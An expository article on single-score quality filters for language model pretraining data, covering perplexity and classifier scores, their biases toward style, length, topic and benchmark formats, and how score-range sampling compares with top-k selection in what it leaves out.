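# Single-score quality filters in language model pretraining, and the case for sampling across score ranges

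## How is web text scored and filtered before a language model is trained on it?

A quality filter for language model training data is a program that gives each document a single quality score and uses it to decide whether the document goes into the training set. Developers run these filters before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Training runs use trillions of tokens (Llama 3.1, in 2024, used 15 trillion), and only the web supplies that much text. Much of this text is useless for training, such as navigation menus, advertising, keyword lists and duplicates, and there are billions of pages, so developers have to automate the selection.

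Some companies crawl the web themselves, but most published datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007 and now holds petabytes of data.

### From crawl to pool

Web text goes through roughly the same sequence of steps everywhere between the archive and the training set. The first is text extraction, in which software strips the HTML from a page and keeps the prose. The choice of software affects both speed and how much text is kept. AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, ran two common extractors over 10,000 Arabic pages. One was 33 times faster than the other and returned 2.76 times as many words, some of them from menus and similar clutter.

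Next, a small classifier identifies the language of each page. The pipeline then cleans the text with crude rules that take little compute. For example, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Duplicates are removed next, usually with MinHash, which reduces each page to a set of numerical fingerprints of its short word sequences and treats pages with matching fingerprints as near-copies. Penedo's group tuned MinHash to find pages that are at least 75% alike. Most pipelines compute a quality score and select pages only after these steps.

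In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with 252.6 billion documents. Filtering by language and by rules left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. They then used quality scores to help choose their web training data from this pool.

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) found in *Nemotron-CC* that conventional cleaning rules removed 18% of the tokens that a quality classifier rated highly, so they score text before cleaning it and apply the rules only to text that scores low. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loss of good technical writing, and a pipeline that separates technical sites from the rest early on.

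### Three kinds of score

The oldest of the scores in common use is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a document of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every token of a page a probability of one in fifty has a perplexity of 50 on that page. Lower is better. To turn this into a filter one needs a reference model, and Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, trained theirs on Wikipedia, one small statistical model for each of 48 languages. They computed every page's perplexity and split each language into equal thirds: head, middle and tail. Pages in the head read like Wikipedia, at least to a model that looks back only four words. Wenzek and colleagues published all three thirds and left the cut to their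 users.

A more recent variant trains a small neural network on the pool itself and discards the pages farthest from the median perplexity, which removes both suspiciously predictable pages and unpredictable ones. This method is slow. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) needed 216 hours of GPU time to filter 6 billion tokens this way, a very small corpus for pretraining.

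The second kind of score, used in classifier-based quality filtering, measures how closely a page resembles a reference set, a small collection of text that the developer trusts. In the method's basic form, described in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), the developer trains a classifier to tell the reference set from ordinary web pages, scores every page by how confidently the classifier places it with the reference set, and keeps the highest-scoring fraction. The best-known example is DCLM, from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024). Its classifier uses fastText, a fast program that works from words and short word sequences, and was trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples, drawn from instruction-and-answer texts in the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset and popular posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and the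 other half were random web pages. DCLM keeps the highest-scoring 10%.

The third kind of filter is a small classifier trained to reproduce a large language model's ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They prompted the model to build up each rating point by point, and to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because it otherwise tended to favour abstracts of scientific papers. They then fitted a simple regression to 410,000 of these ratings, using vectors that a ready-made model produced from the page text, and checked it on the remaining 50,000. They used the regression to score all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, their cleaned web dataset, and kept pages with a rounded score of 3 or more as FineWeb-Edu. Scoring the full dataset took 6,000 GPU hours. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report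 on language models for phones and other small devices, gives a figure of under 1,000 hours for the same job using fastText on a single 80-processor server, which partly explains why DCLM's less compute-intensive approach has stayed popular.

Pages can be selected using any of these scores, as long as each page has one. Which qualities raise a page's score is a separate question.

### Turning scores into a training set

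Suppose a pool of ten pages, with invented scores on the 0-to-5 scale, and a budget that has room for three.

| Page | Score | Top-k selection (k = 3) | Fixed threshold of 3 | Score-range sampling: odds on the first draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics lesson | 4.6 | keep | keep | 19% |
| Encyclopedia entry on volcanoes | 4.1 | keep | keep | 17% |
| Guide to essay writing | 3.7 | keep | keep | 15% |
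| Museum page | 3.2 | drop | keep | 13% |
| Local news report | 2.4 | drop | drop | 10% |
| Recipe with a long preface | 2.2 | drop | drop | 9% |
| Film review | 1.7 | drop | drop | 7% |
| Forum thread on engine repair | 1.3 | drop | drop | 5% |
| Shop listing | 0.8 | drop | drop | 3% |
| Keyword spam | 0.2 | drop | drop | 1% |

Top-k selection takes pages from the top of the ranking until the budget is full. A fixed threshold keeps every page that meets it, whatever the budget. Four pages pass here. In a pool of pure spam none would, whereas top-k selection would still return the three least bad pages. FineWeb-Edu uses a threshold. DCLM keeps a fixed percentage of pages, which amounts to top-k selection with k proportional to the size of the pool.

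Score-range sampling draws pages at random from a wide band of scores, usually with better odds for higher-scoring pages. The last column uses about the simplest rule possible, which makes a page's odds proportional to its score. The physics lesson is still the most likely pick, but the first draw falls outside the top three almost half the time. The engine-repair thread, which both cut-offs always discard, can now be drawn. The spam can be drawn too, which is the drawback of the method. Practical sampling rules let the developer set how steeply the odds fall as scores decrease.

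Strict quality filters remove most of the text they score. FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so its filter removes about 91% of text that had already passed every earlier step. DCLM's classifier removes 90% of documents at the same stage. The finished DCLM dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, 1.6% of the 240 trillion in the raw collection that Li and colleagues started with. Su and colleagues estimate that around 80% of both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu is near-duplicates, which leaves roughly 1 trillion distinct tokens in DCLM and 0.2 trillion in FineWeb-Edu.

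### How developers compare filters

The standard way to compare filters is to train several small models, each on the output of a different filter, because nobody can tell by reading a sample whether a filter helps. The models have the same architecture, settings and number of training tokens, and they are all tested in the same way, so any difference in their results should come from the data.

Penedo and colleagues ran most of their filter tests on models with 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 28 billion training tokens, then confirmed the results with longer runs of 350 billion tokens. Li and colleagues defined five sizes of experiment, from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. To check whether small runs predict the results of larger ones, they compared scores across ten ways of building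 a dataset. Scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 412 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion. This is decent support for using small experiments to predict results up to 7 billion parameters, but it does not extend to the larger sizes at which companies train their main models.

One of the two kinds of test measures benchmark accuracy, the share of questions in a fixed set that the model answers correctly. The most common benchmark here is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. ARC consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Li and colleagues also report CORE, an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

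The other test measures the newly trained model's perplexity on a fixed body of text, such as Wikipedia articles or Reddit posts. A perplexity filter instead uses a fixed model to score documents. The two kinds of test can disagree, and which filter does better depends partly on the text being predicted. FineWeb-Edu beats FineWeb on school-type benchmarks, but when Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, the FineWeb model predicted general web pages, Reddit and Twitter better, while the FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code.

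Small differences in accuracy may also be due to chance, since training runs on different random samples of the same dataset will not score the same. AlOtaibi and colleagues trained models of 1.23 billion parameters on 25 billion Arabic tokens each. A fastText filter raised average accuracy from 34.03% to 34.29%, and an educational filter raised it to 34.70%. When they repeated the training three times on their final dataset, the results had a standard deviation of 0.35 points. The fastText gain is smaller than this, and the educational gain is about twice the standard deviation.

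Few experiments are repeated because each training run takes so much compute. *MiniCPM4* reports that a single run of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes 1,200 GPU hours. To use less compute, the MiniCPM team trained a nearly finished model on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the dataset under test, which took about 110 GPU hours.

### Why developers filter at all

OpenAI used a quality classifier to filter Common Crawl for GPT-3 in 2020. In 2024, two groups published their data along with controlled comparisons that showed substantial gains from score-based filtering.

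Li and colleagues tested seven scoring or pruning methods on 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 28.8 billion tokens. Without any of them, the CORE score was 27.5. Perplexity filtering raised it to 29.0 and the fastText classifier to 30.2, while ranking pages by how many others link to them lowered it to 26.1. At 6.9 billion parameters, stricter filtering did better, with CORE rising from 38.7 when the top 20% of documents were kept to 39.8 with the top 15% and 41.0 with the top 10%. The choice of reference set mattered even more, since the same classifier with Wikipedia as its reference reached only 35.7. A 7-billion-parameter model that the group then trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less computation. That result reflects the whole training recipe, including added code and mathematics, so the smaller comparisons isolate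 the filter's effect better.

FineWeb-Edu also produced large gains on some tests. A model with 1.71 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens, scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, up from 33% and 46% with FineWeb. It passed 33% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, a rival open dataset, needed about 300 billion. *MiniCPM4* later compared FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb using models with 1.2 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 3 points higher on MMLU and almost 11 higher on the easier half of ARC, but 2.8 points lower on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 0.7 lower on HellaSwag. FineWeb-Edu mostly improves school knowledge, so its gains far outweighed its losses for developers with limited budgets who cared most about MMLU.

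The scores from 2024 are still in use. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists FineWeb-Edu among its training sources. AlOtaibi and colleagues rebuilt the educational classifier for Arabic, with a more lenient threshold of 2. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) applies both the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers to other languages. In its tests with 1-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, data filtered by a version trained only on English ratings still outperformed a multilingual dataset without such a filter. *MiniCPM4* keeps text that a fastText classifier scores above 0.5. Ettinger and colleagues use a DCLM-style score for their 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. Instead of applying a single cut-off, they drop the lowest-scoring pages and repeat the highest-scoring ones up to seven times, a practice called quality-aware upsampling.

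Several other teams rely on Nemotron-CC. To build it, Su and colleagues ran three classifiers over the same pages, gave each page the best of its three rankings, and sorted the pages into five tiers from low to high. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) draws its general web text mainly from this collection. Teams use the tiers differently. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training on the top three. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) repeats the best tier and gives no weight to the medium tier, which held 46% of the tokens in the original collection.

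The Nemotron developers used the classifiers to pick the best of a batch of web pages translated into English. After training of the 30-billion-parameter model had begun, they discovered that some high-scoring pages were advertisements and small talk.

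## What does a single quality score actually measure?

A quality classifier like DCLM's learns to distinguish a reference set from ordinary web pages, without being given a definition of quality. Any difference between the two sets, including length, tone or layout, can affect a page's score, which helps explain why some advertisements score highly. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which reports scores from ten classifiers, uses "quality" to mean a page's predicted usefulness for pretraining, which is itself a stand-in for benchmark results.

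### The ratio behind the score

Assume that half of the classifier's training examples come from the reference set and half from the pool. Write p_HQ(x) for the probability of drawing document x from the reference set, and p_LQ(x) for the probability of drawing it from the pool. The subscripts stand for "high quality" and "low quality", the usual labels, although the pool contains plenty of good pages too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given document came from the reference set is

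s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

An ideal classifier would output exactly this number. Dividing top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), with r(x) = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x)

Since s increases with r, ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by the ratio r. A page can have a high ratio because the reference set holds a lot of text like it, or because the pool holds very little. Two documents with invented probabilities show the difference.

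| Document | Probability in the reference set | Probability in the pool | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 10 | 0.91 |

Document B is four times rarer than document A in the reference set but forty times rarer in the pool, so it scores far higher. Top-k selection therefore picks B before A, even though A is more typical of the reference set.

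A cut-off distorts the mix further. Pages below it disappear, and pages above it stay in whatever proportions they had in the pool. With the cut-off at 0.5, both documents pass, and random draws from the filtered pool return A forty times as often as B, although A is only four times as common in the reference set. With the cut-off at 0.9, only B is left. In general,

p_selected(x) = w(x) × p_HQ(x), where w(x) = 1 / (Z × r(x)) if r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

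Here τ is the ratio at the cut-off and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The filtered pool would match the reference set only if w(x) were 1 for every document. Raising the cut-off sets w(x) to zero for more of the reference set's own documents, so a strict filter would also remove part of the reference set.

This derivation comes from Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, an Apple paper presented at ICML 2026 as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. The derivation describes an ideal classifier, whereas a real one can only approximate the ratio from a condensed version of each page (a vector of 384 numbers in the Apple experiments, word counts in fastText).

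### Better benchmark results, worse prediction of the reference set

If filtering made the training data more like the reference set, a model trained on the filtered data should predict the reference set better. Its loss on that set, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, should be lower.

To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on 8 billion tokens each. Their pool was RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens, and they always kept enough of it to train without repeating pages. They built a separate classifier for each of five reference sets:

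- OpenOrca, 3 million documents generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4
- the DCLM mixture of OpenHermes and Reddit explanations
- KnowledgePile, a collection of scientific blogs and papers
- OpenWebMath, which holds mathematical web pages
- the 2,250 or so questions of ARC-Easy, the easier half of ARC

For each reference set, they varied the fraction of the pool they kept and measured the resulting models' accuracy on ARC-Easy and their loss on that reference set.

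Accuracy mostly rose as the filter became stricter, except with OpenWebMath, where it dipped at the strictest settings, probably because the remaining pages were too specialised. But for four of the five reference sets, loss on the reference set fell at first as the filter removed pages and then rose again, often while a large share of the pool remained. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. Loss and accuracy improved together only when ARC-Easy was the reference set.

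The rise in loss has a formal reading. For a model that had learned the distribution of its training data perfectly,

loss on the reference set = H(reference) + KL(reference ‖ selected)

The entropy, H, is the unpredictability of the reference set itself, which no filter changes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the distribution of the selected pages is from that of the reference set. A rise in the loss therefore means that the two distributions are further apart, to the extent that a model with 350 million parameters approximates an ideal model.

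To find out where the loss came from, the group scored KnowledgePile with its own classifier and split it by score into ten equal parts. As the filter got stricter, loss on the top tenth fell steadily and loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. Averaging the loss over all ten parts gives the U-shaped curve. The models had become very good at predicting the part of the reference set that looks least like ordinary web text, and worse at predicting the rest.

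That part happens to be useful for the benchmark. The group compared text vectors and found that the high-scoring tenths of KnowledgePile lay closer to the ARC-Easy questions than the low-scoring tenths did. They also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on either the top tenth or all of KnowledgePile, using the same number of tokens. Only training on the top tenth improved the model's ARC-Easy results.

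The ratio is low both for noise and for good prose of a kind that is common on the web, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Nait Saada and colleagues think the low-scoring text in a reference set is probably worse, because it resembles a pool full of noise. They may be right about some of it.

### Imitating the reference set directly

A developer who wants to imitate a reference set can use importance sampling, which draws pages so that the selection has the same mix as the reference set. In the example above, it would aim to draw A four times as often as B. The Apple group used CRISP, a version that sorts the pool into clusters of similar pages and samples each cluster according to how much of the reference set falls into it. They needed 4,096 clusters to capture OpenOrca and about 260,000 to capture ARC-Easy.

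As expected, importance sampling gave models that predicted the reference set well. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, these models were also more accurate on ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca, the classifier-filtered data gave higher accuracy, even though importance sampling does find pages that resemble the reference set. So the usual explanation of why classifier filters work, that they find web pages resembling a trusted collection, fails in the case where developers rely on it most.

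Nait Saada and colleagues found that filtering can produce a more accurate model than training directly on a large reference set, though many developers think of filtering as a substitute for such a set. They scored the pool with the OpenOrca classifier and kept the top 20% as a new reference set, big enough to train on without repetition. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier to recognise the new set, filtered again, and trained another model on the top 1% under the same conditions. That model reached 53.8%.

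The experiment does not fully support the group's conclusion that filtering can beat direct training on high-quality data even when that data is plentiful. Their large reference set is itself filtered web text, so both models were trained on subsets of RedPajama, and the comparison is close to one between a loose filter and a strict one. It is still unknown whether filtered web pages would beat an unlimited supply of text like the original OpenOrca.

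### Does a higher score mean cleaner text?

The same paper proposes a definition of data quality that does not depend on any reference set. Take two datasets, one supposedly clean and one supposedly dirty. The clean one is better "data-conditioned" if a model trained on it predicts the dirty data at least as well as a model trained on the dirty data does:

loss(trained on clean, tested on dirty) ≤ loss(trained on dirty, tested on dirty)

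With a perfect training procedure, a model trained on the dirty text would be the best possible predictor of that text, so training on clean text could never do better. Real training is imperfect and stops after a fixed number of tokens, so a model can learn faster from text with clearer patterns. When a model trained on clean text predicts the dirty text better than one trained on the dirty text, and there is enough clean text, a developer has no reason to train on the dirty text at all.

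The group first tested this on data they had damaged themselves, shuffling the tokens in a random share of RedPajama's documents to produce a series of datasets from intact to fully scrambled. As expected, a model trained on less scrambled data usually predicted more scrambled data better than a model trained on the more scrambled data itself. The intact dataset was the exception, perhaps because a model needs to see some scrambled text to predict it. The group found much the same pattern in models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and in curves fitted to extrapolate further, although the effect shrank as the number of training tokens grew.

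The order did not hold when the researchers ran the test on datasets ranked by the OpenOrca classifier. Training on higher-scoring pages did not generally give better predictions of lower-scoring ones. When they split the pool into score bands, models trained on the middle bands did better than those trained on either end. Some even predicted the top 5% of pages better than a model trained on that top 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse.

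This test may be unfair. Scrambled text differs from intact text only by the damage done to it, but a forum thread differs from an encyclopedia article in vocabulary and purpose, so there is little reason to expect encyclopedia articles to be better training data for predicting forum threads than other forum threads are. A score can fail this test and still be useful, but it can't then be read as a scale from dirty to clean. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the score has more to do with similarity of style and subject. Differences in vocabulary and purpose are a weaker explanation for the top 5% result, since the supposedly best text was not the best training data for predicting text of its own kind.

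### Why filter, then?

The group still recommends filtering, mainly to remove bad text at scale, and advises developers against using it to select a tiny, high-quality subset. When they plotted the scores and text vectors of the kept pages, those pages were far from the discarded ones but not especially close to the reference set. A small trusted collection is too uniform to train on alone, but developers can still use it to train a classifier that filters a larger, more varied pool.

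Their benchmark results support this advice less clearly than their loss results do. Accuracy on ARC-Easy kept rising as the filter got stricter for most reference sets, and the top 1% beat the top 20% in the two-stage experiment. They also searched for the best fraction to keep across several model sizes, training budgets and reference sets, but found no clear trend after accounting for noise. No reference set was best on every benchmark, although the DCLM mixture was a good all-round choice. The case for "remove the bad" over "find the best" therefore rests mainly on loss results, and on models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

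### Length and topic as shortcuts

A classifier can pick up on features that have little to do with quality, such as length. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that their OpenOrca classifier gave higher scores to shorter pages. Changing the mix of lengths within OpenOrca did not eliminate this preference. It disappeared only when they trained the classifier on ordinary web pages chosen to match OpenOrca's documents in length. The KnowledgePile classifier did not favor shorter pages.

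The classifier is working correctly here. If short documents are more common in the reference set than in the pool, shortness raises the ratio, and even an ideal classifier would use it. To remove the preference for short documents, the developer has to change the reference set or the pool, because a better classifier trained on the same data would have the same preference.

With another reference set, greater length can raise a score instead. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a reconstruction of OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, whose reference set was books, Wikipedia and a collection of other web pages. On 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 percentage points, with topic and pronoun use held constant. Topic had larger effects. Compared with articles about food, articles wholly about Donald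 Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

The same work compares the filter's scores with three outside judgements of quality:

- **Factual reliability.** The scores of about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones showed no significant difference.
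- **Essay grades.** Across 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The essay question mattered far more. Answers about whether advertisements make products look better than they are passed much more easily than answers about travelling in a group, a question that invites personal stories.
- **Literary prizes.** Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize tended to score lower than fan fiction.

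This filter is old and simple, and newer ones may not favor all the same kinds of text. The result on news still matters, because any classifier that relies on style and vocabulary will classify an unreliable article written in newspaper style as a newspaper article.

### Scores that copy a language model's ratings

FineWeb-Edu's small classifier learned to predict a language model's ratings, so the ratio does not apply to it. At best, such a classifier returns the average rating that the language model would give to pages similar to the one being scored. Here the developer does define quality, in the instructions to the language model. But the language model can rely on shortcuts when it applies those instructions, and so can the classifier when it imitates the ratings.

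Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) measured how much presentation alone can change these scores in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They sampled 100,000 pages from FineWeb and had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep every fact, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers from the Nemotron-CC project, each trained on ratings from a different model.

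| Classifier | Mean score, original pages | Mean score, rewritten pages | Share lifted over the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

One of the pages was a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea. The rewrite described it as a notable cup of tea and gave the steeping times in the third person, and the FineWeb-Edu score rose from 0.52 to 2.76. That rounds to 3, so the review would now pass the filter. The score of a blog post inviting readers to reply with haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a lesson plan about binary code, already high, hardly changed (4.17 to 4.15). In a further test on 20,000 pages in each of 26 subject categories, the average score rose in every category.

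Some of this increase is justified, because the rubric behind FineWeb-Edu gives credit for coherence and a clear, consistent style, and a rewrite can supply both. The exact percentages are approximate, since automatic rewriting introduces errors, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge. But putting a tea review into the third person doesn't turn it into a school resource, so a gain of more than two points on a five-point scale suggests that the classifier treats encyclopedic style as a strong sign of educational content.

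To test whether the fault lay with the classifier or with the language model it copies, Llama 3.1 70B, three master's students rated each of 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu rubric. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's, which suggests that Llama's ratings were already too high.

The 0.77 figure describes a selected sample of 100 documents, not the web as a whole. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose the documents from those whose scores changed most under rewriting, where the ratings are probably least trustworthy. They also spread the sample evenly over the language model's scores. High ratings are rare on the web, so this over-represents them, and a second rater will tend to give lower scores to pages that the first rater scored unusually high. Some of the gap would probably appear even if the language model were no more generous than the students on average.

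Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, found a shortcut of a different sort. Their method asks a language model, GPT-3.5, which of two texts is better by a given criterion, such as educational value or writing style. A small model then learns a score s for each text, such that

probability that B beats A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A)))

A text that scores one point above another should therefore win a comparison between them about 73% of the time. Comparing pairs seems to be easier for a language model than grading texts one at a time. Wettig's group ranked ten documents by writing style, and GPT-3.5's pairwise choices had a rank correlation of 0.79 with that ranking, compared with 0.61 for its grades from 1 to 10. On pairs with clear differences, its choices matched the group's more than 97% of the time for three of the four criteria, and 92% of the time for the amount of facts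 and trivia.

When Wettig and colleagues read samples of the scored text, however, they found that some of the pages rated highest for educational value were about education, mentioning schools and universities without teaching anything. They suggest that a better prompt or a stronger judge might fix this, but do not report how often it happens.

### Different scores, different rankings

These scores differ on which pages are best more than we would expect if they were all noisy measures of one underlying quality. Su and colleagues compared the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a single Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. They listed the 1,000 websites that contributed most to each classifier's high-scoring pages, and only 368 websites were on both lists. Perplexity is also more closely related to some qualities than to others. Across a million passages, Wettig and colleagues found that the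 probability Llama 2 7B gave a text had a rank correlation of 0.50 with its score for writing style, but roughly zero (−0.02) with its score for required expertise.

A score can also be reliable in one part of its range and poor in another. Top-k selection only requires the classifier to be right near the cut-off, but a developer who wants to treat mediocre pages differently from fairly good ones needs a sensible order across the whole range. A classifier trained only to separate two groups gets little training in ordering the pages in between. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test of ordering in which a language model compared pairs of documents in a tournament to produce a reference ranking of about 100. Both of the developers' classifiers agreed with this ranking better than DCLM and FineWeb-Edu did. However, the judge was also the developers' own, which may have given their classifiers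 an advantage, and 100 documents is a small sample.

### Likeness to the benchmarks

The reference sets that do well when developers compare filters resemble the benchmarks in format. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that DCLM's reference set consists mostly of instructions and questions with their answers. Most benchmarks also consist of questions and answers.

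*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, tested how quality classifiers rank benchmark questions. The models' developers mixed 35 questions with their solutions (15 from MMLU, 10 from the school mathematics test GSM8K and 10 from GPQA, a set of hard science questions), each as a separate document, with 99,965 ordinary pages from FineWeb. They ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked these questions high, though less consistently. Gaperon's own classifier, trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not noticeably favour them. Overall, the classifiers known for producing better models from less data ranked benchmark questions higher.

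One consequence is contamination, in which a model trains on questions later used to test it. If a filter keeps only the top 5% of documents and a benchmark question is among them, that question becomes twenty times as common in the training data as it was in the pool. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that 27.7% of MMLU questions and 32.3% of ARC-Easy questions appear in the DCLM dataset. For most benchmarks, the share of questions found was lower in a single unfiltered crawl from 2025, but that crawl was also much smaller, so the filter may not account for all of the difference.

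How much contamination inflates results is uncertain. The ten models examined in *Gaperon* scored 4 to 8.5 points higher on MMLU questions that appear in OLMo 2's training data, which was filtered with the DCLM classifier, than on the other MMLU questions. But models from other developers also showed this gap, and OLMo 2's own gap of 6.2 points was near the middle of that range. The questions in OLMo 2's data may be easier, or the same web pages may be in all the models' training data.

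A filter can raise benchmark scores without letting any test questions into the training data, by selecting more text on the subjects and in the formats that the benchmarks use. *Organize the Web* (2025) estimates how much of the gain comes from this. It sorts web pages into 576 combinations of topic and format and measures what share of each filter's output falls into each. It then draws random pages in the same shares, ignoring the quality scores, and trains models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens. The random pages reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain over nine benchmarks and 73% of its gain on MMLU. For DCLM the figures were 35% and 56%, so a much larger share of its gain came from choosing particular pages within each combination.

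Most of FineWeb-Edu's average advantage, then, came from changing the subjects and formats of the training text, and only a small part came from selecting better pages within each subject and format. The changed mix helps on tests that draw on the same subjects and formats, but it can hurt on others. In the same experiments, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 1.5 points lower on HellaSwag than a model trained on random pages.

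## What is left out when only top-scored documents are kept?

A filter that changes the mix of subjects in the training data has to remove a larger share of some subjects than of others. Researchers find out which ones with an audit. They label a large sample of documents by topic, language, or the author's occupation or region, run the filter over the sample, and work out each group's retention rate, the share of its documents that survives. They then compare it with the overall rate:

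group's share after filtering = group's share before × (group's retention rate / overall retention rate)

When a filter keeps 10% of all pages, a group with a 10% retention rate makes up the same share of the dataset as before. A group with a 2% rate falls to a fifth of its former share, and one with a 50% rate grows to five times its former share.

Few web pages identify their author, which makes it hard to label pages by who wrote them. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) takes its labels from the "about me" and "about us" pages on which people and companies describe themselves. It found 10.3 million websites with such a page in Common Crawl, and paired each of these pages with another picked at random from the same site. The filter scores this second page.

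Lucy and colleagues sorted the sites into 50 topics by vocabulary and named each topic after its most typical words, such as "fashion, women". They used a small language model to pick out the roles people gave themselves, so "I am a potter and a father" yields two roles. Other software matched place names to countries and labeled about 91% of sites correctly. They did not label race or gender, since few people state them on these pages.

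### Sampling and top-k selection on the same pages

Wettig and colleagues used the AboutMe pages to audit their QuRating scores for writing style, facts and trivia, educational value and required expertise. For each criterion, they kept 10% of the pages by top-k selection and, separately, 10% by score-range sampling at a temperature of 2. A temperature of zero gives top-k selection, and raising it moves the rule towards uniform random choice, which corresponds to an infinite temperature. A filter with no skew would keep 10% of every group.

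| Group | Criterion | Kept by sampling | Kept by top-k selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral fellows | Required expertise | 22% | 66% |
| Classroom teachers | Educational value | 17% | 45% |
| Celebrants, who lead weddings and funerals | Writing style | 16% | 49% |
| YouTubers | Writing style | 8% | 4% |
| Online shops | Educational value | 7% | 2% |
| Bands | Educational value | 6% | 1% |
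| Manicurists | Facts and trivia | 6% | 1% |
| People who call themselves "momma" | Required expertise | 6% | 1% |
| Sites from Southern Europe | Writing style | 12% | 20% |
| Sites from Southern Asia | Writing style | 8% | 5% |

Top-k selection skews the data in the same direction as sampling, but far more strongly. With sampling, a postdoctoral fellow's page is almost four times as likely to pass the expertise filter as a "momma" page. With top-k selection, it is about 66 times as likely, although the published figures are rounded to whole percentages, so the true ratio could be from about 45 to 130.

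An expertise filter is meant to keep researchers' pages, but its losses are harder to defend. Quilters and florists are among the groups it cuts most, although both crafts take years to learn. Wettig and colleagues point out that selecting for expertise or facts reduces the share of pages from people in conventionally female roles, and that selecting for educational value reduces the share from performers. Top-k selection keeps 25% of photography sites when it ranks pages by writing style, but only 2% when it ranks them by educational value. Under each of the four criteria, sampling keeps only 7% of online shops and top-k selection keeps 2 to 3%.

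These figures are extremes because Wettig and colleagues list only the five most amplified and five most suppressed groups of each kind. Some of the milder ones may be noise. Lucy and colleagues worked with 780 roles, the smallest of which had about 1,000 sites. With that many small groups, chance alone could push the lowest retention rate down to around 7%. Chance could therefore explain the 8% for YouTubers, but their rate falls to 4% under top-k selection, which suggests a real effect.

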